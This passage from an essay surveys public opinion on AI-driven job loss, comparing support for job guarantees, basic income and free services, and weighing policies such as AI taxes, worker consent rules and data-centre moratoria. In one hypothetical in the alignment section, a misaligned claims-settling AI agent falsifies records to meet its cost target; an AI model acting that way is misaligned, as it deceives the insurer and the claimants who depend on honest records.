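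His proposal that games could replace work has less support. Older people with hobbies tend to have better mental health, but healthier people may have more hobbies, and most of the people in these studies had spent their lives doing useful things. Volunteers benefit more when they are appreciated, which suggests that being useful matters in itself. That would be a problem for a life made up of games. Playing with friends might meet some of the same need, since teammates can depend on each other even if no one else needs them.

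Looking after grandchildren resembles one of Bostrom's surviving purposes, because a child may want a grandparent even when a babysitter could do the same job. Grandparents who occasionally look after grandchildren tend to have better mental health, although full-time care is often a strain. Nobody has studied deep redundancy itself, because even the richest lottery winners still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn a language.

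## Jobs, cash or public services: the support people prefer

Anyone who loses a job to a machine will need support. A government could offer them another job, pay them an income, or make things like health care and housing free. When pollsters make people choose between a job and an income, more choose the job, but many of those people would also accept the income.

### A survey in 64 countries

The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project worked with the Windfall Trust on a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, and reported the results in *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Respondents compared two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions. The other guaranteed everyone an income, and work was no longer central to life. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), Perrigo's article for *TIME*, reported that 52% preferred the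 society with jobs, 39% preferred the one with guaranteed incomes, and 9% had no preference.

Jobs led in every region with a reasonably large sample, though only by 47% to 41% in North America. People with precarious finances also preferred jobs, except for those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

The sample was far from representative of the world's population. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% of respondents were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to digital technology than most people. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the exercise a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. But the result was probably not what the Windfall Trust, one of the sponsors, hoped for. Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global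 dividend that would share AI wealth.

The choice was also between a guaranteed income and better jobs than most people have. Only 27% of respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world. The 52% who chose jobs may therefore have wanted better work than they currently had.

Respondents explained their choice in their own words and then voted on one another's explanations. When voting on reasons for preferring jobs, 60% agreed that work was part of their purpose in life, and 59% agreed that meaningful work provides purpose, stability and social connection. The same share, 59%, agreed that a society without jobs would run too great a risk of crime and drug problems. This last reason is about how other people would behave, so someone could agree with it and still be confident of spending their own free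 time well.

Respondents differed most in how much they feared other people's idleness. Agreement that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence" ranged from 10% among Buddhists to 75% in Indonesia. These figures are very uncertain because the groups were small (an average of 16 respondents per country), but other statements about idleness produced similar gaps.

On the income side, 62% agreed that "people can do meaningful things without having to work just to survive", and the same share liked the idea that everyone could do what they most wanted without worrying about money. Supporters of the income society therefore accepted that people need a purpose but denied that it has to come from a paid job. One explanation from undecided people, which drew 72% agreement, described a conflict between the freedom of having an income and the purpose and company that work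 often provides.

### Free services at home, cash from a global fund

The survey also asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services such as health care, education, transport and housing came first with 57%, and direct cash came last with 10%. This preference hardly varied with income or region. Aaron Bastani also favoured free public services over cash in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*.

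Yet when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% of respondents wanted it to send cash straight to people, and only 9% wanted government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. In the survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right, and 27% trusted it. Corruption was the most common worry about a fund, named by 49%, and only 11% wanted governments to appoint its council members.

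Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because free services at home would normally come from the same distrusted governments. People may feel they can at least see whether a local clinic is open, whereas money from a global fund could disappear in a ministry without outsiders noticing. The wording probably mattered too. One question was about a community, which can't buy a hospital with small payments to individuals, and the other was about deliveries from a distant institution.

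When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of respondents said AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% thought companies owed people for training AI on their personal data without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common answer in two regions, narrowly in Europe (41% to 39%) and clearly in the Middle East and North Africa (50%).

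Compensation is for people who lost something, and it can end when they find work again. If AI is a common inheritance, everyone has a claim on it, including people who never had a job. But respondents didn't go as far as supporting an equal dividend. If money were short, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty.

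### What unemployed Austrians wanted

People who choose guaranteed jobs in an online survey may never need one. For *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, Lehner (2026) interviewed 1,215 unemployed Austrians, who might need such a job, by telephone between May and July 2021. He described two schemes to them. The first would offer anyone unemployed for more than a year a publicly funded job in local non-profit work, which they could refuse. The second would pay everyone in Austria an unconditional basic income but abolish existing social benefits.

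Lehner randomly assigned each person one of three amounts, which applied to both schemes. The lowest, €1,000 a month after tax, was about the average unemployment benefit. €1,500 was a low wage, and €2,000 was what someone a third of the way up the wage distribution earned.

| | €1,000 a month | €1,500 a month | €2,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support guaranteed jobs | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Support a basic income | 53% | 63% | 71% |
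| Support both | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Would accept a guaranteed job themselves | 34% | 69% | 84% |

Guaranteed jobs had more support than the basic income at every level, but hardly anyone saw the basic income as competing with them. Between 20% and 28% of respondents supported only the jobs, and between 1% and 6% supported only the income. Lehner concludes that the two policies complement each other.

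The last row helps to distinguish wanting to work from wanting the pay. At €1,000, the job paid little or no more than many respondents already received without working, yet about a third would have taken it. At €1,500, that share doubled. Some unemployed people therefore seem to want a job for its own sake, but most wanted it to make them better off. At the lowest pay, about 35% of respondents supported the scheme but would have turned the job down, so even among the unemployed, some of the support for guaranteed jobs is support for offering them to other people.

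Besides not requiring work, the basic income would have replaced respondents' existing benefits, while the job scheme took nothing away. Those benefits averaged about €910 a month, so a basic income of €1,000 would have left the average respondent only €90 better off, and some would have lost money. Losing benefits should have mattered much less at €2,000, when almost everyone would have gained, yet jobs led by 20 points at both amounts. The loss of benefits therefore probably explains little of the gap, unless people worried about losing help that cash could not easily replace.

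Unemployed people also tend to support such policies more than everyone else. About 46% of all Austrians supported a basic income in 2016, compared with 62% in Lehner's sample. The few respondents who opposed both schemes even at the higher amounts were generally healthier, received higher benefits and had held more prestigious jobs. Respondents who had been unemployed longer were somewhat less keen on guaranteed jobs, although that scheme was designed for them. They may have grown used to not working, or they may have been out of work so long partly because they didn't want that kind of job.

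### How the question changes the answer

American polls have found large majorities both for and against handing out money. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from job losses caused by AI, and 54% wanted it to create good-paying jobs. Only 17% wanted it to give people money directly, and 15% wanted it to do neither. Trump's supporters preferred jobs to money by 51% to 13%, and Harris's by 57% to 21%.

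The comparison was uneven, because the jobs would be "good-paying" while the money would only cover basic needs. Under the jobs option, new jobs would be available, which is weaker than guaranteeing one to each person. A job guarantee also beat basic income in the larger Blue Rose survey that Ramamurti published. Younger and older people were more likely to prefer the guarantee, while middle-aged people were more evenly split. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more likely to prefer basic income than Trump voters were.

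Basic income gets much more support when people aren't asked to choose between it and other options. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 62% support for it in a poll conducted for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The table compares that poll with a Gallup poll for Northeastern University and a Pew survey described in the World Economic Forum's *The majority of Americans are against a universal basic income* (2020).

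| Poll | Who would receive the income | Who would pay | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2017 | Workers who lose their jobs because of AI | Not stated | 48% | 52% |
| Pew, 2020 | All adult citizens, at about $1,000 a month | The federal government | 45% | 54% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Every American, enough for basic necessities | Big technology companies, through a tax | 62% | 22% |

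The questions asked in 2020 and 2025 differed too much for the table to show whether opinion shifted. Rasmussen's question, given in full in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), began with the statement that many economists believe AI will eliminate millions of jobs. It then asked people for their view if that happened, and named a payer that few respondents would mind taxing. In 2020, Pew gave no such reason for the payment. When Pew asked in 2017 about a guaranteed income in a world where robots did many human jobs, 60% were in favour. A few months later, Gallup found 48% in favour.

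Heartland had no reason to exaggerate support for basic income. Two of its staff wrote in The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming* that the result "should alarm anyone" who values limited government, especially since 60% of conservatives agreed with the idea. By contrast, 28% of Republicans supported the version of basic income that Gallup asked about in 2017.

Support also depends on who pays. In Gallup's poll, 48% of Americans supported a basic income. Of those supporters, 80% thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% would pay more themselves, which is 22% of all Americans. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found that 65% favoured a federal job guarantee paid for by people earning over $200,000 a year. Support was 75% in a second group, who were told the tax would apply only to incomes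 above $1 million.

The fairest comparison therefore keeps the tax the same. In 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked voters about several uses for a tax on AI companies. A job-creation programme had 74% support and a basic income had 59%. This 15-point gap was much smaller than the 37 points in Blue Rose's forced choice because people could support both. As in Austria, most people would accept either policy, but jobs are more popular.

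Other polls found similar preferences. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies that Blue Rose tested by showing people short arguments for and against each one, then requiring them to support or oppose it. Labour-market policies, such as retraining, won considerably more support than income support, new taxes or changes in ownership. Jacobin's *Americans (Still) Support a Federal Jobs Guarantee* found that support averaged 59% across nine polls since 2018, ranging from 46% to 74% depending on the wording.

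According to Jacobin, American support for guaranteed jobs was lower when the proposal included guaranteed health care or a high minimum wage. Higher pay increased support in Austria, but the Austrians were unemployed and might have received the pay themselves, while most of the Americans would have been thinking as taxpayers or employees.

Cash can also come first when a survey offers different options. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents surveyed in June 2026 could choose as many policies as they liked. The most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay all Americans a dividend (39.9%), followed by free retraining (37.3%), though the gap is too small to matter in a sample of 1,000. The list did not include a job guarantee.

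Few of these polls told people how large the income would be. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas, discussing a 2026 poll in The Argument, pointed out that support must depend on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000 a year. A typical worker could not pay her mortgage on $15,000, but might leave her job if she received $50,000.

In a 2019 Gallup survey, about three-quarters of people in Britain and Canada favoured basic income as support for workers displaced by AI, while a slight majority of Americans opposed it, according to Hot Air's *Universal Basic Income has majority support in the UK and Canada* (2019).

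### Who deserves help

One reason people prefer jobs to cash is reciprocity, the idea that anyone who takes from a common pot should put something in if they can. In an April 2026 survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, 75% would require adults on welfare who don't have disabilities to work or look for work, and 22% would not. The Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026) reports this result and adds that almost 80% of Wisconsin voters endorsed a similar rule in 2023.

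The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people use five criteria to judge whether someone deserves help: reciprocity, how far they are to blame for their situation, how much they need, how grateful they seem, and whether they belong to the same group as the person judging. Europeans consistently put old and sick people ahead of the unemployed.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI should do well by these standards, since they need help through no fault of their own. A universal income does worse, because it also goes to the rich and to people who could work but don't want to. A job guarantee avoids both objections, since rich people are unlikely to apply for a public job and everyone who takes one gives something in return. Lehner notes that the lack of a work requirement is among the most disputed features of basic income. In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise,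 a "participation income" for people who work, study, care for others or volunteer. Payments with such conditions often attract more support than unconditional ones.

Reciprocity may not matter in a world where machines do nearly all the work. People resent supporting someone idle because they have to work harder to do it. If machines produced everything, an idle person would take a share of the output but wouldn't make anyone else work harder. The think tank asked about today's welfare benefits, in an economy with plenty of jobs, so the answers can't show whether people would apply the same rule after the jobs had gone.

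Alaska's oil dividend suggests that Americans don't insist on work in return for every payment. It goes even to people who have never had a job, yet the two Heartland writers recommended it as a model in the same article that rejected basic income. They complained that a basic income "disconnects compensation from contribution". Alaska's dividend does that too, but they preferred it because it is small and leaves people with a reason to work. People may also see oil money as a return on something they already own, which is how nearly half of respondents in the 64-country survey thought of AI.

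### Doubt that the payments will last

Doubt that a guaranteed income would last may explain why so many people choose jobs. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, told Perrigo that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in getting a good and stable income from the AI economy. But Neff did not take part in the 64-country survey, which did not ask people how long they expected a guaranteed job or income to last.

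But a public job depends on the government as much as a public payment does, which weakens this explanation. The Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression, closed in 1943 after war production had created jobs for the unemployed. Someone who doubts that Congress would keep funding a basic income has as much reason to doubt that it would keep funding public jobs.

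A job may still feel safer because, when it ends, the worker keeps her skills, her references and the colleagues who might know of other work. While employed, she can also put pressure on her employer in a dispute by refusing to work, unless the employer created the job only to keep her busy. These advantages hold as long as other employers are hiring, and would shrink as machines took over the jobs they offer.

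### How supporters of basic income reply

Supporters of basic income object that it is misleading to ask people to choose between a job and an income, since anyone who receives a basic income can also have a job. Most recipients in the German and American trials kept working. The polls that let people support both policies suggest that the public also thinks people can have both.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, told Data for Progress that basic income was the only policy in its poll that would help people who keep their jobs but earn less because of AI. For example, a worker whose pay falls from $30 to $22 an hour as AI makes her skills easier to replace would get nothing from retraining or unemployment insurance. He also said that everyone should have a share because everyone's work had gone into the data used to train AI.

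The economist Guy Standing doesn't think more jobs are the answer to insecurity. In Common Dreams (2018), he called the twentieth-century belief in putting more people into jobs, for longer, "a trap into which many on the left fell". He thinks people with unstable work are less likely to hold this belief because they never got used to a steady job. The evidence for that is mixed. In the 64-country survey, people with precarious finances preferred guaranteed jobs, as other respondents did, and only those who also disliked their work were evenly split.

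### What a job guarantee would have to solve

Several American politicians now propose public jobs as the answer to AI. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports that Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to fund public jobs with a tax on AI and says there is plenty of work to do, such as looking after old people, repairing infrastructure and teaching children. His model is the WPA, though he concedes that it had flaws.

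The cost of a job guarantee would depend on how many people needed it. A full-time job at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year. If 7 million people took one, roughly the number of Americans now unemployed, their wages would total $364 billion a year. A basic income of $1,000 a month for 267 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, almost nine times as much. But each job costs more than four times as much as each basic income, so the guarantee would become more expensive once about 62 million people had joined, more than a third of the workforce. These figures exclude the guarantee's spending on managers and materials, and the money a government could recover through taxes from well-off recipients of the basic income.

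Half of American employees earned less than about $24 an hour in 2024, so millions might leave private employers for a public job at $25 an hour. Supporters would welcome the pressure on those employers to raise wages, but it would also give employers another reason to buy machines, as Lafargue expected in 1880.

A job guarantee also requires someone to find useful work for everyone who applies. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) describes a platform that promises union jobs to people who lose theirs, without specifying how the programme would work. One of the party's candidates mentioned green infrastructure and health care. A 58-year-old accountant can't become a nurse in a few weeks, and a local council can't easily plan its services around workers who may leave as soon as a better job appears. If the government made people take the jobs or lose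 their benefits, the guarantee would become a work requirement, which critics such as Standing fear.

Existing programmes show that a job guarantee is possible despite these problems. According to Lehner, India's rural scheme has employed between 5 and 100 million people a year since 2006, and France has a growing network of districts that offer jobs to the long-term unemployed. Austria ran a pilot in Marienthal itself from 2020. Lehner and the economist Maximilian Kasy found that participants had higher incomes and more of the things Jahoda thought a job supplies.

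All these schemes created work that still required people. If machines could look after the old and repair the roads better than people, a guaranteed job would either make the service worse or leave the worker with little to do. Some work might survive because the public wants a human to do it, as Friis and Riley found for childcare, therapy and the clergy, but those occupations probably could not employ everyone. People who told pollsters that work gives them a purpose might find little purpose in a job created only to keep them employed.

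## What the public asks of AI in the economy

A guaranteed job or income helps people after a machine has taken over their work, but many of the public's demands concern what happens before that. People want AI to behave well, such as by telling the truth and stopping when told to. They want rules about deployment, meaning which tasks companies give to AI, how fast, and with whose agreement. They also want a share of the proceeds. An AI company could meet the demands about behaviour and still leave people unhappy about deployment and money.

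### Whose goals an aligned AI serves

Aligned AI reliably pursues the goals intended for it and stays within the intended limits. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. In practice, the developer sets general limits, such as a refusal to help build weapons, and the business that deploys the system gives it work within those limits. The people whose jobs are at stake usually give it no instructions.

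Suppose an insurer tells an AI agent to settle claims as cheaply as the law and its policies allow. An aligned agent would read every claim carefully, pay what the insurer owes and report its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one might falsify records to meet its cost target. With the aligned agent, the insurer could then dismiss its 400 claims handlers and keep their wages as profit. The handlers would receive no share of the gain, even though nothing had gone wrong with the AI.

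Better alignment could even speed up such dismissals, because an insurer can't safely replace its staff with AI that makes up facts. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, AI is aligned from the start, and the owners of hardware still end up with nearly all the income.

A developer could try to build concern for workers into an AI system so that it refused to help plan redundancies, but a competitor would probably sell one that would help. The developer would also be making a political decision for everyone else, which few people want AI companies to do. A legislature could apply one rule to every company, and voters could replace the legislature if they disliked the result.

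How AI behaves still matters, because people can't share the output of machines that nobody controls. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when voters had to choose, they leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

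### Which tasks workers would hand over

The most detailed evidence on deployment comes from workers judging their own tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

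Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of tasks met that threshold. The threshold is strict, because 2 meant "slightly" and 3 meant "moderately". Only about 6% of tasks averaged 2 or less and about 7% averaged 4 or more, so workers typically wanted AI to take over part of almost every task but all of very few.

In 69% of the answers favouring automation, workers said it would free time for more valuable work. They mentioned repetitive tasks and better quality in 47% each, and stress in 26%. Workers who expect to spend the saved time on better work assume they will still have a job, so the results describe what people want from a tool, which may be quite different from what they want from a replacement.

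Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, and their average rating favored automation for only 17.1% of their tasks. One wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose automation might threaten their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, so many workers would give up a task despite one of these reservations.

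Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which tasks current systems could do. The study places tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep in a "red light" zone. To see where investment was going, the team matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers did not want to automate. The number of companies per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted automation, so investors seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than defied them, perhaps because employers buy the software.

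The study's other main finding is less secure. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts did. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, which leaves about a quarter where workers chose less. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration each task would need to go well, but interpreted the answers as how much involvement workers wanted. A worker who doubts that AI is accurate would say a task needed a lot of collaboration, even if she would gladly stop doing it. Among workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in spoken interviews, 45% distrusted its reliability, and 23% feared losing their job.

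The researchers recruited workers through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so people who dislike working online are probably missing. They finished in May 2025, and AI has since become much more capable, which makes the experts' ratings more outdated than the workers' preferences.

Americans want firmer limits on AI that judges people. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as a person made the final decision. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor. Companies could meet all these demands and still employ far fewer people.

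### Hopes and fears in Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic (2026) is one of the largest surveys of American opinion about AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells AI and has asked governments for particular rules, including compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models. It also wrote the lists of hopes and fears that respondents chose from. But some of the results are unflattering to AI companies. Only 15% of respondents trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts.

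When respondents picked their top three hopes, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and 36% included helping people with disabilities. 23% included technological progress, and the same share included making life easier in general. None of these hopes requires anyone to give up a job. Hassabis's promise of cures therefore seems closer to what the public wants than Musk's promise of optional work, although both men call the result abundance.

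Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so the 64% includes a good deal of mild concern. Job loss came first among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Like job loss, criminal use, surveillance and terrorism could result from an AI doing exactly what its user wanted, and people feared these three more often than AI "going rogue".

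Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, as it did the British adults in Haslberger's experiment, but people who fear AI may also avoid it. Nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated AI most capable, such as research. Shao and colleagues found workers more welcoming, possibly because their study described an AI that could do the whole task and recruited people who were comfortable online.

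For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, then used Claude to sort their answers. These people liked the product enough to keep using it, and Claude asked about their hopes before their fears, so the finding that 67% viewed AI positively is weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The interviews are more useful for understanding what people mean when they say they want to save time.

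Asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, 19% of respondents wanted to do their job better, 11% wanted time for family, friends and leisure, and 10% wanted financial independence. Many first talked about productivity, but when Claude asked what it would make possible, they said they wanted to be at home more. An entrepreneur in Honduras came close to the old utopian picture: "Relaxing while my AI gets the work done, builds the wealth." Here the entrepreneur owns the AI, so nobody else has to agree to share its earnings.

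Half of those interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% mentioned losing the time saved to checking the AI's work or meeting higher expectations. A French freelance programmer said, "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place." The fifteen-hour week failed to arrive for much the same reason, as rising productivity went into more output rather than shorter hours.

People who control their own work seem more likely to keep the gains from AI. Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and others who worked independently, 47% reported real economic benefits from AI, compared with 14% of employees in institutions. A self-employed translator who finishes in half the time can take on another job or take the afternoon off, while an employed translator may be given more documents. People who run businesses may also be more willing to tell success stories, so control over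 work may not explain the whole gap.

More users complained that AI was unreliable (27%) than worried about jobs and the economy (22%), but concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. Another 12% worried about losing meaning or creativity. This suggests that money and security matter more to these users, although some who worried about jobs must have had meaning in mind too.

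### What people want from government

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The share who thought it was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

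Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important, so the order of the aims is better evidence of their priorities than the percentages. Protecting workers ranked well above competing with China.

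"Human control" doesn't specify which humans are in control. The insurer's claims agent would still be under human control if it replaced the claims handlers. Protecting workers is therefore a separate demand, and the public apparently considers it about as important as human control.

Although a majority thinks AI is moving too fast, CBS News found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Anthropic's survey, 27% put slowing AI among their top three remedies, compared with 47% for making AI companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety before growth.

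In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most people also doubted that government policy would ensure the technology is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, from May. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

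People are more specific about help for workers. In the *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026), 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes now to help workers change jobs. Respondents supported advance notice of layoffs, free training at community colleges and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up a worker's pay if her new job pays less than the old one. The poll also found that 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers.

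Kornbluh and Rodney, who work for the organisations that ran the poll, conclude that workers want help with the transition, "not a check to sit it out". But wage insurance also gives people money, though they have to take a new job to get it. Supporting retraining doesn't mean rejecting an income either, since most people accept both when pollsters let them choose both. The poll also found that 69% of workers believed AI could create more opportunity than it eliminated. Retraining makes sense to people who expect new jobs, but it would do little for anyone in a society that no longer needed workers.

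### Taxes on AI and limits on replacing workers

A tax on AI use would charge companies according to their spending on AI, the computing power they use or the amount of text their models process. Besides raising money, it could remove a bias in the tax system. Kornbluh and Rodney cite Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson, who argue that America taxes labour more heavily than capital and so subsidises machines that are hardly more productive than people.

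An American employer who pays a worker $50,000 also owes payroll tax of 7.65%, which brings the cost to $53,825. An AI system that does the same work for $52,000 is cheaper only because of the payroll tax. A 4% tax on AI would raise the system's cost to $54,080 and save the job. If the system cost $20,000, the AI tax would raise its cost to $20,800, and the employer would still replace the worker.

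The tax would then bring in $800, while the government would lose $7,650 in combined employer and worker payroll taxes. The rate would have to be about 38% to replace that money. A rate that high would also discourage useful AI, including software that helps nurses with their notes without replacing anyone. Companies could also avoid the tax by running their models abroad, unless it applied wherever the computers were. Free Systems calls for research on taxing unusually large profits instead, but does not call for such a tax now. Governments would find it harder to identify those profits than to measure electricity use.

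Limits on replacing workers protect jobs directly. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but the governor vetoed it. Such a rule keeps drivers employed, but it also makes everything that travels by truck more expensive and, once the trucks drive well, leaves the drivers sitting in them with nothing to do.

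Which companies a limit on AI affects depends on how it is designed. A ban on dismissing staff because of AI restricts companies that already have staff, while a new competitor can start with machines and undercut them. A rule that every truck needs a driver covers both existing and new companies. Foreign competitors can't easily avoid it, since delivering groceries in Minnesota requires driving there, but a similar rule for software or accounting would send work to countries without such a rule.

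### Worker consent and shorter weeks

Under a consent rule, a company would need the agreement of the affected workers before it automated their jobs. Hollywood has had a limited version since a strike in 2023, with studios needing an actor's consent to create a digital replica and having to pay for it. A consent rule would give workers a legal substitute for striking, which loses its force when production no longer depends on them.

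Suppose 100 workers earn $60,000 a year each, $6 million in total, and an AI system could replace them for $1 million a year. The company would save $5 million a year. In Jacobs's survey, a slight majority of workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed 80% of their salary. If these workers felt the same, the company could win a vote by offering them $4.8 million a year and still come out $200,000 ahead. If the system cost $2 million, the company would save only $4 million, which wouldn't cover the offer. Requiring workers' consent would thus allow automation only when it saves enough to compensate them.

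The objection is that existing workers would collect most of the gain. Customers would not get lower prices, young people who never had the job would get no payment, and the company would have little reason to invest for $200,000. Workers who loved their jobs would still lose them if they were outvoted. A competitor with no employees would need nobody's consent, so companies that bargained with their workers might go out of business. Few American private-sector workers have a union to negotiate for them.

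A shorter week spreads the remaining work among more people. If five employees have only enough work for four, all five can stay by working 32 hours each instead of 40. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, according to Free Systems. Employers would then pay 25% more per hour, so output per hour would have to rise by 25% to cover the increase. At the postwar average productivity growth of 2.1% a year, that would take about eleven years (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 1.021), with no rise in weekly pay during that time. Faster productivity growth from AI would shorten that period.

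A shorter week would raise the cost of labour until productivity caught up, giving employers another reason to automate. Lafargue welcomed this effect because he wanted the machines, but a union trying to save jobs might not. Hospitals would need a quarter more nurses to staff the same wards, and workers in tradable industries would still compete with workers in other countries. A shorter week also can't protect a worker whose job has disappeared.

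### Data-centre moratoria and the cost of going slower

A moratorium stops companies from building new data centres in a town, county or state for a fixed time or until rules are in place. It appeals to local people because it is one of the few decisions about AI they can influence, through planning permission and access to the electricity grid. If enough places adopted one, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and companies would have less reason to replace people with AI.

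If only a few places join a moratorium on data centers, developers build elsewhere. A company in Maine can replace its bookkeepers with a model that runs in Texas, and Maine then loses the bookkeepers' jobs as well as the construction work and property tax. Many opponents of data centers may care more about electricity bills, water and noise than about employment, so a moratorium could satisfy them without protecting any office jobs.

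In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll from an advocacy group that favours regulation, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. Only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules. Many people who back a ban seem to do so because it is the only restriction they are offered.

All these measures could slow growth. If one of them cut growth from 3% to 2% a year, the economy would be about 18% smaller after twenty years than without the measure (1.02²⁰ ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ 0.82). That would leave less to share, including less for the pensions and dividends that people without jobs would need. Workers whose incomes would otherwise have fallen could still prefer the smaller economy, as in the case where output doubles and nine households in ten lose.

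President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. This objection is strongest against measures that slow AI development itself, such as a national moratorium, because whoever has the better models may gain military as well as commercial power. It is weaker against a rule about who drives trucks in Minnesota. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't see why China's choices should stop Americans from being more humane about AI. An international agreement would weaken the objection, but no country can arrange one alone.

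### When anxiety becomes backlash

In May 2026 Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who writes Free Systems, argued that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet begun a political backlash, by which he means concrete demands for punitive policies as well as negative feelings. He pointed out that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important. When an April Fox News poll asked voters to name their top issue in their own words, at most 1% could have named AI.

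A month later, Balara (2026) reported in *Fox News Poll* that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The two results are compatible, because people who never bring up AI themselves may still call it urgent when a pollster asks. That kind of concern rarely decides how they vote.

Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. He calls the number arbitrary but notes that, in recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and two points would have been enough to change the winner in 2024. People also judge the economy by what happens to neighbours and others like them, so the anger could spread well beyond those who lose their jobs. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose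 as the economy weakened, so voters might react differently, and perhaps more angrily, if jobs disappeared during a boom.

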